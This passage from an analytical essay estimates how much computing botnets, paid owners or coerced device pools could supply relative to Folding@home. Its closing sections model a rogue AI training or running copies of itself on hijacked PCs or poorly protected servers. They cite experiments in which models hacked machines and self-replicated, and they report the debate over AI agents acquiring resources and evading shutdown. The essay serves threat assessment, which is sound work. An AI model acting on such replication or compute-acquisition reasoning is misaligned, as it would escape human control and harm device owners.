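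A few operators earned most of the money. Ten campaigns mined 60% of the total, and one of them, which the researchers named Freebuf, mined 163,756 XMR, or 22%. Nine in ten campaigns mined less than 100 XMR. Criminals as a group had a sizable share of Monero's mining, but no one could have used all those machines for one purpose.

Freebuf also provides rare evidence of how many machines were behind the payments. In September 2018, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil reported its accounts to the largest mining pools. One pool banned two of the accounts and told the researchers that these had connected from 5,352 and 8,099 different IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. An account in a smaller campaign had connected from more than 13,000. The Freebuf counts cannot be scaled up to the whole campaign, since the two banned accounts had received only 1% of its earnings. The number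 of addresses can also differ from the number of computers, because a home connection may change its address every few days and be counted several times, while an office full of computers may share one address.

Changes to Monero's mining formula hurt these campaigns more than bans did, because operators had to update the software on every infected machine, while honest miners could just download a new version. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil report that about 72%, 89% and 96% of campaigns ceased at the changes in April 2018, October 2018 and March 2019. These appear from their table to be cumulative shares of all campaigns, including any that had already ended for other reasons. On that reading, about 61% of the campaigns still active after April 2018 had stopped by the October change, and about two thirds of the rest by March.

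Even so, many operators evidently could not or did not update their mining software. Machines with the old version kept calculating hashes that no longer earned the operator anything, while the machines' owners kept paying for the electricity. Running scientific or AI software that keeps changing would require much better control over infected machines than most of these campaigns had.

### Was the Storm botnet a supercomputer?

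The best-known claim about a botnet's computing power is older than Bitcoin. On 31 August 2007, Gutmann (2007), of the University of Auckland, told a cryptography mailing list in *World's most powerful supercomputer goes online* that the Storm botnet easily outperformed BlueGene/L, then the fastest supercomputer. Storm spread through emails that tricked people into opening an attachment or a link. Gutmann used estimates that it had infected between 1 million and 10 million PCs. He based the typical PC on a survey by the games company Valve, which gave a single-core processor of around 2.8 gigahertz and 1 gigabyte of memory. He compared the botnet's number of processors and total memory with those of the top ten supercomputers.

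Matt Sergeant of the email-security company MessageLabs went further, saying that just 2 million of Storm's machines would outperform the top 500 supercomputers combined, according to Stevenson's *Storm worm more powerful than top supercomputers*.

Kletnieks (2007) objected to the comparison the same day, pointing out that Linpack needs fast communication between processors, which a botnet does not have. Gutmann agreed that Storm's Linpack score was likely to be "nowhere near" a supercomputer's. But he stood by the claim about raw hardware and argued that criminals would have little use for Linpack's kind of calculation.

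The number of machines is a bigger problem. Brandon Enright, a network security analyst at the University of California, San Diego, used software he wrote to explore Storm's network and count its members. He estimated that Storm had about 1.5 million infected PCs in July 2007, with 200,000 reachable at any one time, but only 160,000 by October, with 20,000 reachable (McMillan, 2007, *Storm Worm Now Just a Squall*). Antivirus companies had become better at removing it, and when Microsoft added Storm to the cleaning tool it sends to Windows PCs, infections fell by a fifth overnight.

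*Measurements and Mitigation of Peer-to-Peer-based Botnets* (Holz, Steiner and colleagues, 2008) reports between 5,000 and 40,000 machines online at once on the private network that the Storm botnet had begun to use, counted from December 2007 to early February 2008.

Ordinary PCs on Folding@home delivered 1.1 gigaflops each, according to the project's statistics from April 2007. The table applies that rate to each count to estimate what these machines could have done.

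| Count of Storm machines | Number | Petaflops |
|---|---|---|
| Gutmann's range, August 2007 | 1–10 million | 1.1–11 |
| Sergeant's example | 2 million | 2.2 |
| Enright, reachable in July 2007 | 200,000 | 0.22 |
| Enright, reachable in October 2007 | 20,000 | 0.022 |
| Holz and colleagues, winter 2007–08 | 5,000–40,000 | 0.006–0.044 |

As Gutmann said, Storm would have had more raw power than BlueGene/L, which had 0.28 petaflops, if a million PCs were working at once. With the 200,000 that Enright could reach in July, it would have had roughly the same power as BlueGene/L, and by October less than a tenth as much. These estimates use Folding@home's average of 1.1 gigaflops per PC, which may be too low for machines already known to be online because it includes PCs that were off for part of the day. Doubling the rate would put Storm ahead in July but not in October.

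There is no sign that anyone used Storm for computing. During months of monitoring, Holz and colleagues saw it only send spam and flood other computers with traffic. Enright observed the same uses. Spam that pushed up the price of cheap shares was profitable, and Bitcoin, which later let people turn spare processor time into money, did not exist in 2007.

### Millions of devices with little computing power

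Storm also shows how much a botnet's estimated size depends on what researchers count. In October 2007, Holz and colleagues recorded 1,777,886 IP addresses on the file-sharing network that Storm then used to communicate. Each program on the network also had an identification number, and they found only 426,511 of these. In full scans between October and February, they found at most 80,000 participants online at once, many of them uninfected file sharers. Other researchers' software also made the counts less reliable. *The Heisenbot Uncertainty Problem*, by Kanich, Levchenko and colleagues, lists changing addresses and other people's interference among the reasons such scans can misjudge a botnet's size.

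Some recent botnets contain many more devices. Google said in a July 2025 lawsuit that BADBOX 2.0 had more than 10 million, and researchers have estimated that Kimwolf, which became known later that year, had about 2 million. Both consist largely of cheap Android devices such as TV boxes. Their operators have mainly used the devices' internet connections, for example to fake advertising clicks, disguise other people's traffic or flood websites.

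The processors in such devices are weak. Suppose a TV box could sustain 5 gigaflops, a little under a third of what Anderson reported for the main processor of an average volunteer's device. Ten million boxes running full time would then supply 50 petaflops, about as much as 30,000 of the graphics cards in Folding@home's 2020 pool at the native speed its scientists assumed. Routers and security cameras generally have even less computing power.

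Memory is also a limit. A cheap TV box may have 1 or 2 gigabytes, and its own software needs part of that. Training usually takes 16 bytes per parameter, so even the full amount would be enough for a model of only about 60 to 125 million parameters, less than a tenth of what fits on a 24-gigabyte graphics card.

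## How far the volunteer peak limits what unwilling machines could supply

The argument that Folding@home's peak is an upper bound starts from the heat, noise and electricity bills that its volunteers tolerated. A reader commenting on Shilov's article about the exaflop wrote that his overclocked gaming PC had warmed the living room by four degrees and sounded like an airplane taking off for two hours. His complaint was that the project's servers would not accept his finished work. Someone who had never agreed to run the software would have complained about the noise and looked for its cause.

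A hijacked machine should therefore yield less computing than a lent one, and the records of mining botnets mostly support this. A pool of hijacked machines could still match or exceed a pool of lent ones if it had enough machines.

### Five factors

A simple product separates the two questions:

delivered computing = devices × speed per device × fraction of time running × share of speed usable without notice × efficiency on the task

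Consent has the least to do with the number of devices. A volunteer project has to reach people and persuade them, while an intruder only has to find poorly protected machines. But volunteers leave one by one, and hijacked machines can disappear together. The Storm botnet shrank by almost nine tenths in three months.

Volunteered devices tend to be faster than hijacked ones because volunteers tend to own good computers. Anderson described the devices in volunteer projects in 2018 as mostly modern and high-end, with 560,000 graphics chips among 700,000 devices and an average of 11.4 gigabytes of memory. Malware infects badly protected machines, which are often old office PCs. The hidden miner from the gaming company ESEA is an exception because it reached only competitive gamers.

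Volunteers' machines also run more of the time. Anderson's figure for desktops is about 60% of the time, while only 8% of the estimated infections in the BMControl mining botnet were online on a given day. Part of that gap may be due to overestimating the number of infections.

The least certain factor is how much of a machine's speed an intruder can use without the owner noticing. ESEA's customers found its miner in under three weeks. BMControl lasted a year, and its online machines averaged nearly the full output of an ordinary processor, so many owners evidently didn't notice or didn't know what to do about it. There is no comparable measurement for graphics cards, which make more heat and noise.

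Efficiency depends mainly on the task. A hijacked graphics card should do about as well as a volunteered one on independent jobs. Both do badly on work that needs constant communication, and the heavy internet traffic also makes a hidden program easier for an owner or internet provider to notice.

### A million infected PCs

The following numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real botnet. Suppose an intruder controls a million PCs and a fifth of them have a usable graphics card. Each card runs at 1.672 native teraflops, the speed that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed for Folding@home. The hidden program runs a quarter of the time and uses half of the card's speed, and the task suits scattered machines perfectly:

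1,000,000 × 1/5 × 1.672 teraflops × 1/4 × 1/2 × 1 ≈ 42,000 teraflops, or 0.04 exaflops

That is 8% of Folding@home's native peak of 0.53 exaflops. The PCs' main processors would add only 0.006 exaflops, at four cores each and the speed per core that Zimmerman and colleagues assumed.

The result is slightly too low because the 1.672 teraflops figure has already been reduced for some idle time. The table below calculates both pools from the GTX 980's peak and applies each allowance once.

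| Factor | Folding@home's peak | Illustrative covert pool |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics cards | 280,000 | 200,000 |
| Peak speed per card | 5 teraflops | 5 teraflops |
| Fraction of time running | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Share of speed usable | All | 1/2 |
| Efficiency of the software | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Delivered by graphics cards | 0.47 exaflops | 0.06 exaflops |

On this basis, the volunteers supply about seven and a half times as much computing as the covert pool. Its shorter hours and reduced speed account for a factor of 5.3, and its smaller number of cards accounts for the remaining factor of 1.4.

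The next table starts from the 0.04-exaflop estimate and changes one assumption at a time. The low and high values are guesses at a plausible range, guided where possible by measurements of botnets and volunteer pools.

| Assumption | Illustration | Low value → exaflops | High value → exaflops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected PCs | 1 million | 100,000 → 0.004 | 10 million → 0.42 |
| Share with a usable card | 20% | 5% → 0.010 | 50% → 0.10 |
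| Delivered speed per card, in teraflops | 1.672 | 0.5 → 0.013 | 35 → 0.88 |
| Fraction of time running | 25% | 8% → 0.013 | 67% → 0.11 |
| Share of speed usable | 50% | 10% → 0.008 | 100% → 0.08 |

The number of PCs and the speed of their cards matter most. The two factors that depend on secrecy, the share of time a card runs and the share of its full speed it uses, cannot exceed 100%. If no owner ever noticed anything or switched a PC off, the illustrative pool would reach 0.33 exaflops, eight times the original figure but still below Folding@home's peak. An intruder could get the same increase by infecting eight times as many PCs.

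The main weakness of the upper-bound argument is that the number of machines can vary by a factor of hundreds, while secrecy reduces the available computing power by perhaps a factor of eight, or more if hidden programs have to be very cautious. Under the illustration's other assumptions, matching Folding@home's native peak would take about 12.7 million infected PCs, or 0.6% of the 2 billion that Anderson counted. That is only about 40% more than the highest published estimate for the ZeroAccess botnet, which was 9 million.

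The factors also affect one another, which the table doesn't account for. A program that pushes each card harder is easier to notice, so it will lose machines faster. A botnet of 10 million PCs would attract far more attention from security companies than one of 100,000. Both effects make it harder to reach the high values together than separately.

### Billions of PCs, and millions of TV boxes

Volunteers have always been a tiny minority of computer owners, so their peak is not a physical ceiling. But nobody has assembled anything close to that ceiling, with or without permission, and an intruder faces obstacles that a volunteer project doesn't, such as antivirus software and the police.

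A stronger objection is that criminals have already gathered more devices than the roughly one million Folding@home had at its peak. In July 2026, the FBI seized hundreds of domains belonging to NetNut, a company that rented out access to home internet connections. Krebs on Security's *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026) reports that security firms had linked NetNut to Popa, a botnet of at least two million devices such as smart TVs and streaming boxes. Four months later, Google and its partners dismantled XCPE, a botnet of more than 1.3 million Android TV boxes. Krebs on Security's *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* (2026) reports that experts involved in the takedown said it would probably also cut off the botnet's access to more than 10 million other compromised devices, including karaoke machines and healthcare equipment.

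But at 5 gigaflops each, those 11.3 million devices would supply only about a ninth of the computing power of Folding@home's native peak, even if all of them ran nonstop.

The implications for PCs are less clear, because the operators of these botnets sold internet connections to customers who wanted to disguise their traffic or fake clicks on advertisements. A TV box does that job as well as a gaming PC and is usually easier to infect. The operators had no reason to look for fast graphics chips, so their choice of devices is weak evidence that gaming PCs would be hard to collect by the million. It does suggest that criminals have found home internet addresses more profitable than home computing.

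### The 2020 head count with current cards

Even if nobody ever gathers more than 280,000 graphics cards again, 0.53 exaflops is out of date as a limit. The RTX 5090's 32-bit peak is 21 times that of the GTX 980. Suppose 280,000 RTX 5090s delivered a third of their peak, the proportion implied by Folding@home's own estimate:

280,000 × 104.8 teraflops × 1/3 ≈ 9.8 exaflops

If the average card had a more realistic fifth of that speed, the total would be 2 exaflops. Comparing the best cards of each period gives a higher figure. Guru3D's *Folding@home Passes 1.5 ExaFLOPS in compute performance* equates 1.5 exaflops with about 112,000 RTX 2080 Ti cards, or 13.4 teraflops each. The 1.5 exaflops is an x86-equivalent total and the 13.4 teraflops looks like a native speed, but only the speed per card matters here. The RTX 5090 is 7.8 times as fast. If ordinary gamers' cards have improved in the same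 proportion, the cards in a pool like 2020's would now deliver about 3.7 exaflops.

A repeat of the 2020 turnout would probably supply four to eight times as much computing as it did then. Covert pools benefit from newer hardware too. If infected PCs had cards a fifth as fast as the RTX 5090, matching Folding@home's 2020 peak would take about 3 million of them instead of 12.7 million.

Faster graphics cards don't change the comparison between willing and unwilling owners, because the machines in both groups improve. But the same number of cards can supply more FLOPS as hardware improves, so the 2020 exaflop isn't a fixed limit. If the volunteer peak limits anything, it limits the number of good graphics cards that someone can gather.

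### What payment can buy

Cryptocurrency shows that far more people will contribute hardware for money than for science. Epoch AI puts the equipment behind Bitcoin at about $30 billion. It starts with an investor update from the mining company IREN, which estimated the cost of adding one exahash per second (10^18 hashes per second) of mining capacity. The chips cost $18.90 for each of a million terahashes per second. They need 15 megawatts, and buildings and power equipment cost $750,000 per megawatt:

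$18.9 million + 15 × $750,000 ≈ $30 million per exahash per second

The whole network was running at 943 exahashes per second and would cost $28 billion to build at IREN's prices, though that is not what miners actually paid. Epoch AI calculates that the same money would buy an AI data center of about a gigawatt, enough to train a model with 3 × 10^27 operations. That is 150 times Epoch AI's estimate for Folding@home, which was already generous.

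*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) compares electricity use instead. It estimates that Bitcoin used an average of 17 gigawatts in 2022, while the 350,000 H100s Meta planned to have by the end of 2024 would use 0.24 gigawatts at full power.

This shows that the volunteer peak is not a limit on what willing owners can supply, but it is weaker evidence about unwilling owners. Bitcoin miners agreed to take part, and they bought specialized machines that cannot train or run an AI model, many of which sit in large warehouses. Ethereum is a better comparison because much of its mining ran on graphics cards, probably several times as many as Folding@home had, though their owners had also agreed to take part.

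An intruder with enough money could pay owners for the use of their machines instead of breaking in. In 2020, CoreWeave's cards each earned about 60 cents a day from mining, and paying that rate for 280,000 cards would cost about $61 million a year. The owners would not have to know who was paying or why, since a criminal could recruit them through what looks like an ordinary mining or rendering business. They would install the software, leave it running and tolerate the noise, as volunteers do. Payment would attract many owners, and the criminal would avoid the losses that come from hiding the software from them.

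### Owners who cannot refuse

In a coerced pool, owners know that someone is using their machines but cannot easily refuse. A hardware maker could make participation a condition of receiving updates, an employer could install the software on staff computers, and a government could require it in an app that nearly everyone uses. Such a pool would need no publicity, and because it would also need no secrecy, its machines could run at full speed. The upper-bound argument and the evidence from botnets have little bearing on these pools.

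There is good evidence that manufacturers can reach large numbers of devices. Sony added Folding@home to the PlayStation 3's menu, and tens of thousands of consoles were soon running it, though Sony let owners choose whether to take part. In 2020, an anonymous commenter on Shilov's article guessed that the consoles then in people's homes could supply 500 exaflops if their makers allowed it. Even 1% of that guess would be several times what Folding@home had.

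In the XCPE botnet, a manufacturer abused this kind of access. Google concluded that Videostrong, the Chinese company that made the 1.3 million TV boxes, had shipped them with malicious software and sold criminals access to them. Videostrong hid this from its customers, so the pool was covert rather than coerced. A company can thus enroll its whole product line without persuading or tricking each owner separately, but it takes a risk in doing so. Google cut its ties with Videostrong and took legal action against the domains and servers that controlled the boxes.

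Employers have used staff computers for scientific work for decades, through systems such as HTCondor, and Washington University put Folding@home on idle office desktops in 2020. The employer usually owns these machines, so the owner has consented even if the person at the desk has had no say. These pools are limited to the employer's equipment.

No state is known to have required its citizens to contribute computing power from their own devices, so any estimate is speculative. Suppose a government enlisted 20 million PCs, a fifth of them with graphics cards as fast as those Folding@home assumed in 2020. With no reduction for secrecy, they would supply 6.7 exaflops, more than twelve times Folding@home's native peak. With today's cards, they might supply 28 to 52 exaflops.

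But a government or large company has better ways to get computing power. At NVIDIA's 32-bit rating, 52 exaflops equals about 780,000 H100s, roughly half of what SpaceXAI has in its Colossus 2 data center. Twenty million households would pay higher electricity bills, and many would be furious, yet the computing would be unsuitable for most large AI training runs. A coerced pool makes more sense for a state that can't buy AI chips, perhaps because of export controls.

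### Training a frontier model on hijacked PCs

People who worry about AI systems escaping human control have long been concerned that such systems could take over the world's ordinary computers. AI Impacts' *What if you turned the world’s hardware into AI minds?* estimated the world's hardware at a couple of hundred exaflops or more and considered an AI, already a very skilled hacker, that takes over much of it. Nobody knew at the time how much hardware a capable AI would need, so the essay used the human brain as a reference point. More specific estimates are now possible, but they are very different for training a new model and for running copies of an existing one.

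For training, take the million infected PCs again, with current cards. The RTX 5090's 16-bit peak is 419 teraflops, and a fifth of that is about 84. Apply the 24% utilization that Pluralis achieved in its 2026 run:

200,000 × 84 teraflops × 1/4 × 1/2 × 0.24 ≈ 0.5 exaflops

0.5 exaflops × 100 days ≈ 4.3 × 10^24 operations

This is about nine times as much computing as Covenant-72B took and about a fifth of what GPT-4 took. A run of 3 × 10^27 operations, which Epoch AI described in December 2025 as still frontier scale, would take the same pool about 190 years.

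The true figure would be worse, because Pluralis got its 24% from about 60 well-equipped machines. Each hijacked PC would also have to exchange large amounts of data for months without raising suspicion. A covert pool might fine-tune a small model or generate attempts for reinforcement learning, but it looks unable to train a frontier model for the foreseeable future.

### Running copies of an existing model

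Running a model is a much better fit, provided one graphics card can hold it. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could break into a machine and set up a working copy of a model there. Qwen3.6-27B, an openly available model with 27 billion parameters, copied itself in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. In a separate test, one prompt led to a chain of three further copies on machines in different countries in under three hours. The targets were deliberately easy, with known types of weakness and no defenses, so the success rates are weak evidence about real networks.

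Every machine in the experiments had data-center chips. The 27-billion-parameter model ran on one A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, and a 122-billion-parameter model needed two H100s. At 16 bits per parameter, the smaller model takes up 54 gigabytes, too much for any gaming card. At 4 bits, it takes up 13.5 gigabytes and would fit on a 24-gigabyte card. But a compressed model may be less capable, and nobody in these experiments tested one on a gaming PC.

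Models of this size are also improving quickly. Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090 could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. It cautions that developers often tune small models to do well on particular benchmarks, so the practical gap may be longer. *Small models, big threats* (2026) argues that new techniques are rapidly moving capabilities from large AI systems into models compact enough for consumer devices. A separate Epoch AI analysis found that the best openly available models of any size have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of those open models would not fit on one gaming card.

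If one in ten of the graphics cards in the illustrative botnet had 24 gigabytes of memory, a million infected PCs would include 20,000 suitable cards. About 5,000 would be running at any moment, each at half speed, which is enough for thousands of simultaneous copies of a small model. But only one infected PC in fifty could host a copy, which would slow down any AI that tried to spread this way. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) also found that copying succeeded 68.8% of the time when the new copy had to run its own model on a local graphics chip, compared with 93.8% when it could use a model running elsewhere. The agents in this test began with full control of the target machines.

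A very large model would be nearly impossible to run on such a pool. Developers generally don't publish the size of their best models, but suppose one had 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they would take up 5 terabytes and need 209 of these cards to hold them. If each PC had a 99% chance of staying available for the next hour, the chance that all 209 would stay available is only 12%. The 5,000 active cards could hold at most 23 copies of the model, with no spares, and each copy would be very slow because every token would have to pass between dozens or hundreds of homes.

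### Would a rogue AI bother with home PCs?

An AI system could also rent computing power. The illustrative botnet with current cards has a 16-bit peak of about 2.1 exaflops after the reductions for time and secrecy. At the $2.80 per petaflop per hour that Cruz's figures imply for B200s, renting that much would cost about $50 million a year. The rented chips would be easier to use because they would have more memory and fast connections between them.

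Wyke's estimate of the ZeroAccess botnet's income from click fraud works out to $33 million to $73 million a year. If a botnet could still earn that much, its operator could rent about as much computing as it could take directly from a million gaming-era PCs, without putting a heavy load on anyone's graphics card. This fits what botnet operators have chosen to do. Renting also depends on finding a company that will accept the money, but some providers rent out powerful AI servers with few or no identity checks.

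Poorly protected servers would also be more valuable than home PCs. One machine with eight H100s has a 16-bit peak of 7.9 petaflops, about as much as 3,800 of the infected PCs in the illustration. Many servers need protecting. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), the five best-equipped AI developers probably had less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. A much wider range of organizations owned or rented the rest. Volunteer projects provide almost no evidence about how much of this computing an intruder could take.

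Air and colleagues credit METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, with defining the wider threat in 2024 as rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down. Researchers disagree about how much it matters. Skeptics argue that such agents would have to earn money, hide and fight off attacks while using far less computing than the leading AI companies, whose models would keep improving. Gathering more computing would also make the agents easier to find. They also argue that an AI clever enough to succeed anyway would be dangerous for other reasons, and that misbehavior by models inside AI companies is a more urgent problem.

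Those who take the threat more seriously answer that a rogue system could be hard to get rid of without keeping up with the leading companies. Graphics cards are sold around the world with little tracking, and agents could work in many separate groups, so that finding one group would not expose the rest. This argument does not require the agents to control even 5% of the world's AI chips. The disagreement is therefore mainly about how much harm a rogue AI could do with a small share of the world's computing, and less about how much computing it could collect.

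AI companies have given the threat of autonomous replication less formal weight over time. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once treated it as a trigger for stricter safeguards but had dropped that threshold by 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company releases a model. Both companies still describe self-replication as a key capability in scenarios where humans lose control of AI.
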